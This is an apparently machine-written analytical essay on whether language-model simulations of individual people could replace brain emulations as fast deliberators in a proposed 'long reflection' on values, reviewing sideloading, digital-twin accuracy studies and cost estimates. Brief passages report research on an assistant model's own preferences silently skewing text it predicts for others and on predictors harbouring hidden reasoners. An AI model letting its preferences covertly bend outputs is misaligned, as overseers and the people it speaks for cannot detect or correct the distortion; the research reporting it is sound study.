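# Language-model simulations of individual people as substitutes for brain emulations in long reflection on values

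## The proposal to replace brain emulations with simulated people

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions, such as how to use the resources of other star systems. Its advocates expect it to last for centuries at least. Some proposals would shorten it in calendar time by having copies of people do the thinking, since they could deliberate much faster than living people. The copies were originally meant to be brain emulations, which are computer models that reproduce a particular brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built an emulation of a human brain, but engineers can already make a language model imitate a particular person. The question is whether such an imitation could replace an emulation.

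### The long reflection and the case for speeding it up

The philosopher William MacAskill gave an early account of the long reflection in two podcast interviews, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant passages. MacAskill starts from moral uncertainty. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and people today probably hold some views that later generations will find just as bad. If so, it makes sense to keep options open and learn more before committing to anything permanent. MacAskill describes a civilization that has brought the risk of extinction close to zero and has far more intelligence and empirical knowledge than ours, where perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He hopes they would converge on a goal that many value systems can accept, but he also allows for a compromise in which different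 parts of civilization pursue different things.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the period a similar place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In the passage that opens the online essay *For A Deep Reflection*, he puts it after "existential security", the point at which humanity's long-term potential is safe. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to a million years.

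MichaelA quotes MacAskill as wanting AI systems to do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create instructive new experiences, while people keep the decision about right and wrong or hand it over only gradually. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell a capable AI to find out what is right and then do it.

MacAskill thinks delay would do little harm, because even a million years is short compared with the time the universe has left. One reason to compress the reflection anyway is that a civilization that waits for ten thousand years has to stop every government, company and faction from acting first for that whole time, without suppressing the open debate that the waiting is for. The *Long Reflection Reading List* includes several critics of the idea, among them Robin Hanson, whose 2021 essay calls it a "crazy bad idea" in its title, and Larks, whose 2022 title equates it with a great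 stagnation. Another reason comes from an objection in the EA Forum entry, that making humanity safe may already require some of the decisions that people meant to leave to the reflection. If so, moral thinking that starts only after the danger has passed would come too late for those decisions.

Fast deliberators would ease both difficulties. A deliberator running at 1,000 times human speed would complete 10,000 years of thought in ten calendar years, and one running at 10,000 times human speed would take one year. A one-year pause is easier to enforce than a 10,000-year pause, and a society in the middle of a crisis could consult the results. The extra speed would shorten thinking and arguing, but not moral learning that depends on what happens in living people's lives, such as seeing how children turn out under a new way of raising them.

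### Why emulation was the first choice

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A model simulates a system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs and starting conditions, regardless of its internal workings. It emulates the system if it produces those outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

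To build a brain emulation, researchers would first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After death, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut or expand it, image it finely enough to see individual synapses (the junctions between neurons), and trace the wiring. Finally, they would write equations for the neurons and synapses, fit these to the recordings, and run the result on a computer with a real or virtual body attached.

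Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. They say the model fails because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the state of the writer's brain.

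The long reflection depends on how people would respond to arguments they have not yet heard. Suppose two people both oppose a policy, one because it costs too much and the other because it breaks a promise. They give the same answer on a survey, but news that the cost has halved would sway only the first. A record of their opinions does not capture this difference, but a copy of the mechanism that produces those opinions should, because it would include each person's memories, habits of inference, stubbornness and sympathies. Emulation looked like the natural way to build a fast deliberator because it should preserve how a person changes their mind as well as what they currently think.

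According to Zanichelli and colleagues, human brain emulation is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. They report that 104 neurons in it have been fully proofread. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects the first human brain on a computer in the next few decades, not the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away.

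### Christiano's formalization of indirect normativity

Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers schemes that give an AI a procedure for finding out what to value, rather than a list of values. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) set out an exact version of such a procedure in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

The brain-emulation proposal starts with a specific person and defines a mathematical model of their brain as the simplest one that fits a record of the person's inputs and outputs. It then specifies a mathematical environment where the modelled person can think safely, with access to powerful computing resources. The modelled person spends centuries or more there considering what is good, then gives an output that defines the AI's goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal blog post, describes this output as a utility function U, which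 assigns each possible world a number, higher for better worlds.

Nobody has to carry out this computation for the definition to be exact. Christiano compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to calculate. The AI would act on its best estimate of what the person would say. Another of his posts, *Indirect decision theory*, defines U(w) as how good the person would judge world w to be after idealized reflection. The AI should then choose the action a that maximizes E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected value of U given that it does a. This expectation includes the AI's uncertainty about what the person would conclude, so the AI should favour actions that look acceptable across the likely conclusions. Christiano adds a variant in which the person judges actions directly, because worlds are so vast and complicated that someone might have to become a very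 different person to evaluate them.

Christiano wrote that he did not think the 2012 proposal was "an adequate solution to the AI control problem". He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction.

The main objection in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* is that the definition hides choices that could change the answer. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry also helps make people sympathetic to others, which is a reason to keep it. Whoever builds the model has to settle many such points, as well as which person to use and how long to let them think. The author therefore leans towards Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would draw on the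 reflected wishes of humanity as a whole. The objection has force against any constructed deliberator, and a language model gives its builders more such choices than a brain scan does.

Christiano's 2012 proposal also differs from the one at issue here in that its deliberator is hypothetical. Because nobody has to run it, it can be as slow as one likes and use however much computation it needs, and a perfect copy of a brain is no harder to define than a poor one. A plan to conduct the long reflection on actual computers needs deliberators that can be run, so the case for it depends partly on feasibility, where language models have an advantage.

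### The substitution argument

A language model is a program that takes text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm goes through a huge body of human writing and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next.

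There are two ways to make such a model answer as a particular person would. Prompting puts information about the person, such as a biography or an interview transcript, into the text that the model continues, and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on material such as the person's own writings. In either case the result is a simulation of that person, and the target person is the living or dead individual it imitates. It is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, meaning that any likeness it has to the target is in its outputs.

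The proposal is attractive for practical reasons. Anyone with access to a model and enough text can set up a simulated person, which writes faster than people do, and an operator can run many copies at once. Researchers already compare such simulations with the survey answers of the people being simulated. The argument for using them in the long reflection, here called the substitution argument, requires seven premises.

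1. Engineers can build simulations now, and the simulations run faster than people.
2. A simulation matches the target person's present judgements.
3. When it meets new arguments, it changes those judgements as the target person would.
4. Both kinds of match hold through long reflection, over far more thinking than anyone can check against the living target.
5. What the simulation ends with is the right kind of reflected conclusion. That might mean what the target would in fact have concluded, or what they would have concluded with better information and fewer mistakes.
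6. That conclusion gives people a reason to accept it.
7. No controller can bend the conclusion unnoticed, where a controller is anyone who can change the weights, training data, prompts or version of the model on which the simulations run.

If all seven hold, simulations may replace emulations as deliberators, but the argument needs every one. A simulation could match every opinion its target holds today and still respond differently to new arguments, just as the two opponents of the costly policy would differ from each other. It could also match its target perfectly throughout the reflection without showing why one person's conclusion should count for everyone else.

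An emulation is thought to meet premises 2, 3 and 4 without a separate test of each, because if it runs the same causal process as the brain, it should hold the same opinions and keep revising them in the same way for as long as it runs. It fails premise 1, since no one can build a human emulation now. The last three premises remain open for emulations too. Copying a brain does not settle whether the person's unaided conclusion is the one to ask for. An emulated person may have a better claim than a language model to speak for the original, but that would not give the rest of humanity a reason to agree. Whoever owns the computer could also edit the emulation, restart it or keep only the copies whose answers they like.

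Even the claim about premises 2 to 4 holds only for an emulation that copies enough, and learning is the hardest part to copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum memo drafted with an AI model's help, reports that most demonstrations so far keep the strengths of the synapses fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory or learn from an argument. The memo's author thinks an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses would still talk sense but would drift away from the original, much as a person changes under long-term medication, with altered learning, emotion and personality. That emulation would be of little use for a long reflection, because it would have become a different person by the end.

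Work on the fruit fly shows how much a brain model can leave to assumption. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, distinguishes what researchers measured in the model from what they filled in. The wiring and the number of contacts between cells come from a real fly. Another model predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and the researchers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Tests on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions about feeding but not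 others. After a wave of similar demonstrations in September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

The first human emulations might not be fast either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation running only at the speed of a living brain would need between 10,000 and 40,000 high-end AI chips, mainly because the state of its synapses has to stay in memory. The memo projects that the whole world will have 40 million such chips at the end of 2026. If each emulation needed 20,000, using all of them would support 2,000 emulated people.

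## What a language-model simulation copies, and how it is built

A simulation needs far less hardware than an emulation because it predicts a person's words without copying the brain that produces them. Builders have several ways to make a model predict what a particular person would say, and they disagree about how closely it can match that person.

### Reproducing a process and predicting its output

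Let s be the complete state of someone's brain at one moment, and x what they are seeing and hearing. Ignoring chance, the brain turns these into a new state, s′ = f(s, x), which determines the person's next words, u = g(s′). An emulation needs its own version of f, g and the current s. A language model instead computes q(u | c), an estimate of the probability that the words u follow a text c. It has no version of f, g or s, and c contains only what somebody has written down.

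A Berkeley dissertation explains where this estimate comes from. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, writes the true probability as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z is the speaker's state: who they are, what they believe and want, and what they mean to get across. Many different people could have written c, and each would go on in their own way. The formula averages over all of them and gives more weight to the likelier authors. Training lowers the average of −log q(u | c) over a huge body of text, which brings q closer to p. Kang expressly does not claim that this training reproduces the way people produce language.

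To simulate one person, a builder adds text about that person, such as letters or interview answers, to the context c. Each addition makes some possible authors less likely, until the model's prediction is an average mostly over people who resemble the target.

Predicting text well sometimes requires carrying out a process. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, which a model can continue correctly only if it has some way of multiplying. But the model may not multiply the way the author does. One person multiplies by 30 and subtracts 694, another multiplies by 20 and by 8 and adds the results, and both write 9,716. A model trained only on their answers could use either method or neither. Similarly, the two opponents of the costly policy reach the same verdict through different reasoning.

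### Prompts, archives and retraining

The quickest way to build a simulation is to prompt a model with a completed survey or a long interview. *Sideloading* (Turchin, 2024) describes how to do this with much larger records. Turchin ranks facts about a person by how well they predict behaviour. Age, birthplace and mother tongue predict a lot, while the name of a literature teacher predicts almost nothing. He puts a few hundred of the most predictive facts near the start of the prompt, after about 30 general rules that tell the model how to play the character and where the character is at the time. The facts go there because models make better use of what comes early.

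A prompt has a maximum length. In 2024 Turchin's file of facts came to about 300,000 tokens, and a second file, mostly 15 years of diaries, came to about 800,000. One of the models that gave him the best results accepted only 200,000. A common way around the limit is retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in an archive that are relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Turchin likens this to long-term memory, since people also recall most things only when something reminds them. But the model can then use only the passages that the search finds. Someone's view of punishment may come largely from a humiliation at school that a search for "punishment" would not find. Turchin also found that models sometimes strung retrieved facts together instead of answering in character.

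Turchin gives the example of a GPT-3 model that Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned to answer as the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Ordinary readers could not tell its answers from Dennett's, though experts did better than chance. Turchin prefers prompts for practical reasons. Fine-tuning ties the simulation to one model and one provider, every correction costs money, and nobody can inspect the result to see what it has learned. A prompt is a readable file that its owner can correct in a minute and later move to a better model.

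Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues instead in *Guardian Angels* (2026) that a prompt mostly helps a model locate something it already learned in training, so describing an unusual person in a prompt is not enough to simulate them. He reports that giving a chatbot 100,000 tokens of his own writing does not make it write like him. Ordinary fine-tuning also falls short, because a model tends to memorize a statement in one wording and then fail to use it when asked about it in a different way. Branwen would therefore have a model add paraphrases, commentary, and questions and answers to the person's writings before training on them. He would also keep training on new material as it arrives, and have the model ask the person the questions whose answers it finds hardest to predict. This takes more computation, since each training step takes about three times as much as running the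 model.

### Sideloading and the Kiriluk model

Turchin's method, sideloading, takes its name from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, whose hero builds a model of himself to help raise his son after his own death. The person being modelled takes part throughout. Turchin asks the model typical and random questions and shows its more complex answers to a friend. If a fact is wrong, he adds facts. If the tone is wrong, he adds a rule or a sample of his chats, and if the format is wrong, he edits the general instructions. Then he tests again, sometimes with a different language model.

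After about a month of this, Turchin estimated that his model got 70% of the facts about his life right and 20% of his style and personality. He put its capacity for new insight near zero. One of his tests for insight was to ask for an interesting tweet, and most of the results were banal. He also estimated that the model held about a tenth of the memories he could in principle write down. All these scores are Turchin's own estimates, though he did show samples to two friends.

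The model tended to make Turchin sound cruder and more aggressive than he is, which he attributes to stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. It also flattened his views, and it answered difficult questions as an AI assistant instead of as him. Occasionally it did better than he could, because it could draw on all the recorded facts at once. It once traced his interest in transhumanism to events in kindergarten, a connection he had never made but found valid. This gave him useful self-knowledge, but it also departed from what he would have said unaided.

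Having the simulated person correct the model carries its own risk. Turchin warns that a person who spends long enough with the model may start to talk like it. The match would then improve because the person had changed.

The score for insight matters most here, because a long reflection would be pointless if its deliberators could only restate what their targets had already written. Turchin's figures date from 2024, and models have become much more capable since. Yet Branwen, writing in mid-2026, still finds their imitations of him shallow. He thinks GPT-3 modeled "Gwern" better in 2020 than a far larger OpenAI model does now, even though the newer model can draw on more of his writing.

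*Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a more elaborate sideload, of a Russian researcher and transhumanist organizer who died in 2022. The builder collected about 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens, including 2,000 pages of private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and memories that Kiriluk's mother supplied. The software stores every conversation, updates a file of facts, and restarts itself every half hour to plan what to do next. It costs $100 a month to run, plus $10 to $20 for pictures. Sergey Kamenev, Kiriluk's closest friend, judged that the model conveyed Kiriluk's style, slang and interests "with high accuracy". Others reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or their views on consciousness. The model often forgets things and keeps bringing up Kiriluk's unfinished PhD, and the builder has to correct errors by hand every day.

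An AI system wrote the post's overview of the software, so its details may contain mistakes. It says that each reply passes through about 25 steps, several of which add moods and bodily complaints by weighted random choice. After mentioning diabetes, the software does not raise it again for 25 messages. The living Kiriluk's diabetes presumably affected what he said through his blood sugar, tiredness and worries, whereas the software produces similar remarks by random draw. The overview also says that a stronger Claude model "killed Igor's voice" when the builder tried it.

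Kiriluk kept no diaries and could not correct the model himself. Sideloading relies on the target's own judgment of the model, so his mother and friends had to judge it for him. They can say whether a reply sounds like the man they knew, but they are less able to say what he would have thought about a subject he never discussed with them.

### Whether imitation can approach uploading

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth starts from the idea that a program acting on someone's behalf in very different situations needs an ever better model of that person. In the limit, he thinks, the model would amount to an emulation. Someone without a brain scanner could then create an upload gradually, by training a program to predict what the person being modeled does.

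Wyeth takes seriously an objection from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such a program to an alien actress and argues that an actress who has to predict exactly what you will do must be smarter than you are. The argument is that predicting replies takes more computation than producing one. Running a working copy of your brain once would produce one plausible reply. Finding the probability of a particular reply would take many runs, and finding its probability after some unusual earlier remark would also require discarding every run in which the remark did not occur. Training needs these probabilities because a single sampled reply will almost never match what you actually said, and you can learn little from the mismatch about how good the copy is.

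Predicting a person is harder than being that person, so a program trained to do it might come to contain a capable reasoner that works out what the person would say. Nobody could be sure what that reasoner would do in unfamiliar situations. This problem applies directly to language models, because training scores them on the probabilities they give to each next token.

Wyeth would make prediction easier by giving the program recordings of the person's brain activity along with their behaviour. If a system is deterministic and the program has enough information about its state, predicting its next action takes no more computation than running a copy of it. Early in training, the recordings might let the program read off a decision the brain had already made. Later, they would come from further and further before the decision, so the program would have to work it out from an earlier brain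 state. The recordings and other inputs would also have to account for everything in the person's surroundings, so that the program did not have to model the outside world. Because the person keeps learning, the method also needs a theory of how a trained program can keep learning as they do, which Wyeth is still trying to develop.

Wyeth insists on training from scratch. He warns against fine-tuning a huge foundation model because the result might begin far smarter than the person. Current simulations nonetheless start from a foundation model trained on many people's text, and they use no brain data. If Wyeth is right, imitation could one day approach emulation, but by a method that today's simulations do not use.

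Branwen's proposal is closer to present technology because it requires less of a copy. He defines personal identity as personality, values and preferences, so a copy doesn't need the original's memories as long as its preferences and judgments match. He suspects that the main differences between individuals amount to only kilobits of information, which well-chosen questions could draw out. He disagrees with Wyeth about brain data in the near term. Estimating broad personality traits from brain scans as accurately as a questionnaire does may take hundreds of thousands of scans or more.

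Branwen's proposed "guardian angel" would work on its owner's behalf and ask the owner whenever it was unsure. He has founded a company to develop the idea, and in summer 2026 he was exploring a first prototype, trained on his archive of chat logs, essays and online comments. The proposal therefore rests on related research and his experience with existing models, not on a working example.

A guardian angel also depends on a living person who can answer its questions. Branwen argues that its values need to stay stable only within one human lifetime, because the owner can correct any drift. He adds that it probably could not oversee millions of AIs working for "subjective millennia". A long reflection would require work on a similar scale. A deliberator running 1,000 times faster than its target would do almost three years of thinking for every day the target spent answering its questions.

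### The target, or a new person in the target's role

A more basic objection to all of these methods is that a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so when it simulates a real individual, it produces a generic person playing that individual. The result is someone new who shares some traits with the original.

Kang's formula helps show how far this objection is right. However long the record c is, many possible people could have produced it, and the model's answer draws on all of them. When the record clearly indicates an answer, these people agree, and the answer is as much the target's as anyone's. The model fills any gaps in the record with what such people usually say. This seems to have happened with Turchin's cruder double, in which the stereotype overrode the details in his file. A longer record narrows the range of possible authors, so on this account the objection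 is a matter of degree. But a long reflection would spend most of its time on questions the target never considered, and the model's answers to those would mostly reflect what similar people usually say.

The persona selection model, described by Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, further complicates the objection. They hold that a language model learns in its first stage of training to simulate a vast range of characters, including real people. Continuing Barack Obama's speeches, for instance, requires some model of Obama. This stage produces a base model, which only predicts text. Further training selects and refines one character, the helpful "Assistant", to produce an assistant model. They distinguish the model from the character, much as one would distinguish a novelist from the people in the novel.

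On this view, a model may already have a distinct character for a well-documented public figure, but it has none for a private person known only from an interview. The theory also implies that when an assistant model plays a target, the speaker could be either the target's character or the Assistant acting the part. Marks and colleagues discuss layered cases, in which one character plays another and may distort the role.

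One experiment suggests how a distortion could enter a simulation unnoticed. It used a message in which a user asks for a harmless probability exercise if a coin lands heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the assistant model usually gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while the base model stayed near 50%. The predicted words were the user's, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own lines.

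The experiment tested a coin toss rather than a simulated person, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, a simulated person's conclusions could lean towards the Assistant's preferences even though every sentence sounded in character. Marks and colleagues do not know how complete their account is, and they leave open whether a model has goals beyond those of any character it plays.

Kang concludes from a similar distinction that simulations should use base models. The dissertation compares seven pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a further-trained version of it. The models continued real conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and travel planning. On a scale where 1 means two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 against human replies in the Reddit and AI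 chat collections. The further-trained versions scored considerably lower.

In the travel-planning conversations, an assistant greets the user and asks how they are. The real user and the base model both reply that they are fine. The assistant model, told to act as the user, says that it is in town for the day and wants outdoor seating because of COVID. Across the tests, assistant models stated three to seven times as many preferences per message as people or base models did.

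Kang tested whether base models reproduce the range of things that people say and, elsewhere in the dissertation, the opinions of survey populations. Neither test measures whether a model reproduces a particular person. A base model that captures the whole range of human speech could still simulate someone other than the target. Base models were also not always better than assistant models, since one assistant model matched the human pattern of requests, answers and confirmations better than its own base version did.

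Choosing a model to simulate a deliberator also involves a trade-off. Developers train models to reason well over long stretches after the base stage, and that training can make a model less like a person. When predicting human text on Reddit, one 14-billion-parameter base model was about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely options. For the version trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the figure was about 86. Kang offers a partial remedy, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant model picks one without changing it. In the tests, this kept most of the human-like variety. But the assistant model can only pick from thoughts the base model can already produce, so the method would not give a simulated person better ones.

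### Speed and cost

Turchin's model and the Kiriluk model support the first half of premise 1 because they show that people can already build simulations of a kind. Whether a simulation also runs faster than the person it simulates, and by how much, depends on how much text we count as a day of human thought.

If a person thinks at the speed of speech, 150 words a minute, for ten hours a day, they produce 90,000 words, or about 120,000 tokens, a day and 44 million tokens a year. If a model produces 100 tokens a second at $20 per million tokens, it would produce a year of thought in about five days, 72 times as fast as the person, for just under $900. The model's speed and price here are only illustrative, and the time and cost scale with them.

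At 72 times human speed, a simulation would take 139 years to do 10,000 years of thinking, which is far too slow to make the long reflection brief. Finishing in ten years would require about 1,400 tokens a second. Running more copies would not speed up an argument in which each step depends on the one before.

Other ways of counting give very different answers. Branwen gets better writing from models by making them brainstorm, criticize and revise at length, so each finished sentence may take many tokens of preparation. But a philosopher might write only 1,000 words of finished prose in a day. The table uses the same speed and price throughout.

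| What counts as a day of human thought | Tokens per day | Speed compared with a person | Time for 10,000 years of thought | Cost per year of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours at the speed of speech | 120,000 | 72 times | 139 years | $876 |
| The same, with ten tokens generated for each one kept | 1,200,000 | 7 times | about 1,400 years | $8,760 |
| 1,000 words of finished prose | 1,333 | about 6,500 times | 1.5 years | about $10 |

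A model uses its whole prompt for every answer, and none of these costs includes processing it again each time. Turchin found in 2024 that this could cost about $1 per answer for a million-token prompt. At 500 tokens per answer, a year of thought at the speed of speech would take nearly 88,000 answers and add about $88,000, or 100 times the cost of writing them. Storing the processed prompt between answers reduces this, and prices have changed since 2024, but a simulation that draws on a whole life's archive still costs much more than one that works from a short biography.

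Kang puts the cost of a simulated survey participant at roughly $0.02 an hour, compared with $18 to $61 for a real one. The accompanying claim of a 90- to 300-fold saving implies about $0.20 instead, which is close to the $0.24 an hour estimated above for continuous speech. At either price, a simulation is far cheaper than an emulation that occupies tens of thousands of chips.

Elaborate simulations can also be slow. The Kiriluk model takes three to five minutes to reply because many programs work on each answer. A person talking at 150 words a minute would say 450 to 750 words in that time.

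All of these figures assume that tokens measure thought, but people do much of their thinking without words. Someone may drop a position after a night's sleep, or because a friend looked hurt when they defended it, and no amount of text corresponds to either. A reply in the discussion of the Kiriluk model contrasts a person, who has roughly 20 moments of sight, sound and bodily feeling each second, with a model that writes a text about the last few minutes. A model can also use many tokens without making progress, as the Kiriluk model does when it circles back to the unfinished dissertation.

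## How well simulations reproduce a person's present answers

Premise 2 requires a simulation to match the target's present judgements, because even a fast and cheap simulation is no use as a deliberator if it starts with someone else's opinions. Researchers can test this while the target is alive. They collect information about a person, hold back some of the person's answers, have a language model predict them, and compare the predictions with the real answers. Researchers call a simulation built from one person's survey answers or interviews a digital twin. Published results range from nearly as accurate as the person to hardly better than a guess, partly because researchers score digital twins in different ways.

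### Accuracy, correlation and baselines

The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the simulation picks the same option as the person. For rating scales, researchers often give partial credit for a near miss. Dahiya (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, writes this score as

A = 1 − (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / R

where yᵢ is the person's answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the simulation's answer, N is the number of questions and R is the distance between the two ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, R is 6, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

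Dahiya works for Semilattice, a company that sells simulated survey audiences, and reports a score of 0.775 for its model. A score like this means little on its own, because a simulation that knows nothing about the person can also do well. If nearly everyone agrees with a statement, predicting agreement for everyone will usually be right. Researchers therefore need baselines, such as the scores for random answers, for giving everyone the most common or average answer, and for a model that knows only a person's demographics (such as age, sex, race and education), but they often leave these out. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the six checked whether the average answer would have predicted those people better.

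People sometimes change their answers when asked again. To allow for this, researchers repeat the questions, typically after two weeks, and measure how often each participant gives the same answer. They call this rate self-consistency, or test-retest agreement, and many divide the simulation's accuracy by it. If a simulation is right 70% of the time and people agree with themselves 80% of the time, the ratio is about 88%. But dividing by self-consistency also raises the score of a guess made without any information about the person.

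A simulation's accuracy can exceed the person's own self-consistency. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Their answers on two occasions agree when both are usual or both are unusual, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A simulation that always gave the usual answer would match them 90% of the time. A simulation whose accuracy equals the person's self-consistency, a ratio of 100%, can therefore still have room for improvement.

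Correlation, the other common score, shows whether the simulation's answers rise and fall with the person's. Researchers calculate it either across questions or across people. The first method compares one person's list of answers with the simulation's list. A simulation that gives everyone the average answer does well on this, because almost everybody rates certain statements higher than others. The second method takes one question at a time and checks whether the simulation gives higher ratings for the people who gave higher ratings themselves. The average answer doesn't help here, because it is the same for everyone.

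*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models are equally accurate but differ in how well their predictions correlate with answers across people. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel over their lives, and one answers 2 out of 7 while the other answers 4. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model with more information predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the better-informed model puts the two people in the right order. A simulation that deliberates on someone's behalf needs both accuracy and correlation. Getting the order right takes some knowledge of the individual, but a simulation that rates every proposal one point too high will sometimes approve what the person would reject.

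### Simulations built from two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 US adults. The paper's late-2026 revision used the language model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer first spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on social issues, asking follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then took the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey that covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

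For each survey question, the model received some information about the participant and had to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues withheld the participant's answer to that question and dropped questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions. The first column of figures in the table is from Park and colleagues, and the other two are derived from it.

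| How the answers were predicted | Exact-match accuracy | Divided by self-consistency | Share of the gap closed between commonest answer and self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 44% | none |
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation, demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation, interview only | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation, interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
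| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The 85% figure often quoted for this research comes from the 2024 version and is accuracy divided by self-consistency. In the revision, that ratio is 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but it is high partly because predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 59.3/79.5, or 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and self-consistency the simulations close, which is (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or about two thirds. That is still a substantial improvement, and nearly all of it depends on information about the individual, because demographics alone improve on the most common answer by only about one percentage point.

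Park and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on other participants' answers to the test questions, an advantage that a deliberator would lack. A conventional statistical method with the same advantage, using demographics and survey answers, reached 72.6% without a language model. Neither approach can be used on a question that nobody has answered yet.

The interviews also helped in ways that have little to do with a person's values. They contain direct answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. That inference is correct and useful for survey research, but premise 2 concerns judgements, and predicting someone's employment status doesn't show that the model can predict those. When Park and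 colleagues removed 80% of the transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The economic games gave much worse results. In the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that used both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic simulations and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. The two-hour interviews had therefore not helped the model predict how people would treat others when generosity cost them money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when there are incentives. This may matter little if a deliberator should speak for its target's considered opinions, but it matters more if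 a person's real values are the ones that show in what they do.

### The same kind of test on unfamiliar questions

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of 2,058 US participants' answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The creators' language-model simulations of these participants, called digital twins, reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the participants' self-consistency, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the creators tested.

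Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The team registered its plans before collecting data and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain news article or apply for a certain job. Each twin was a GPT-4.1 model with all of its target's earlier answers in the prompt. The team used the partial-credit score and calculated correlation across people.

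| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

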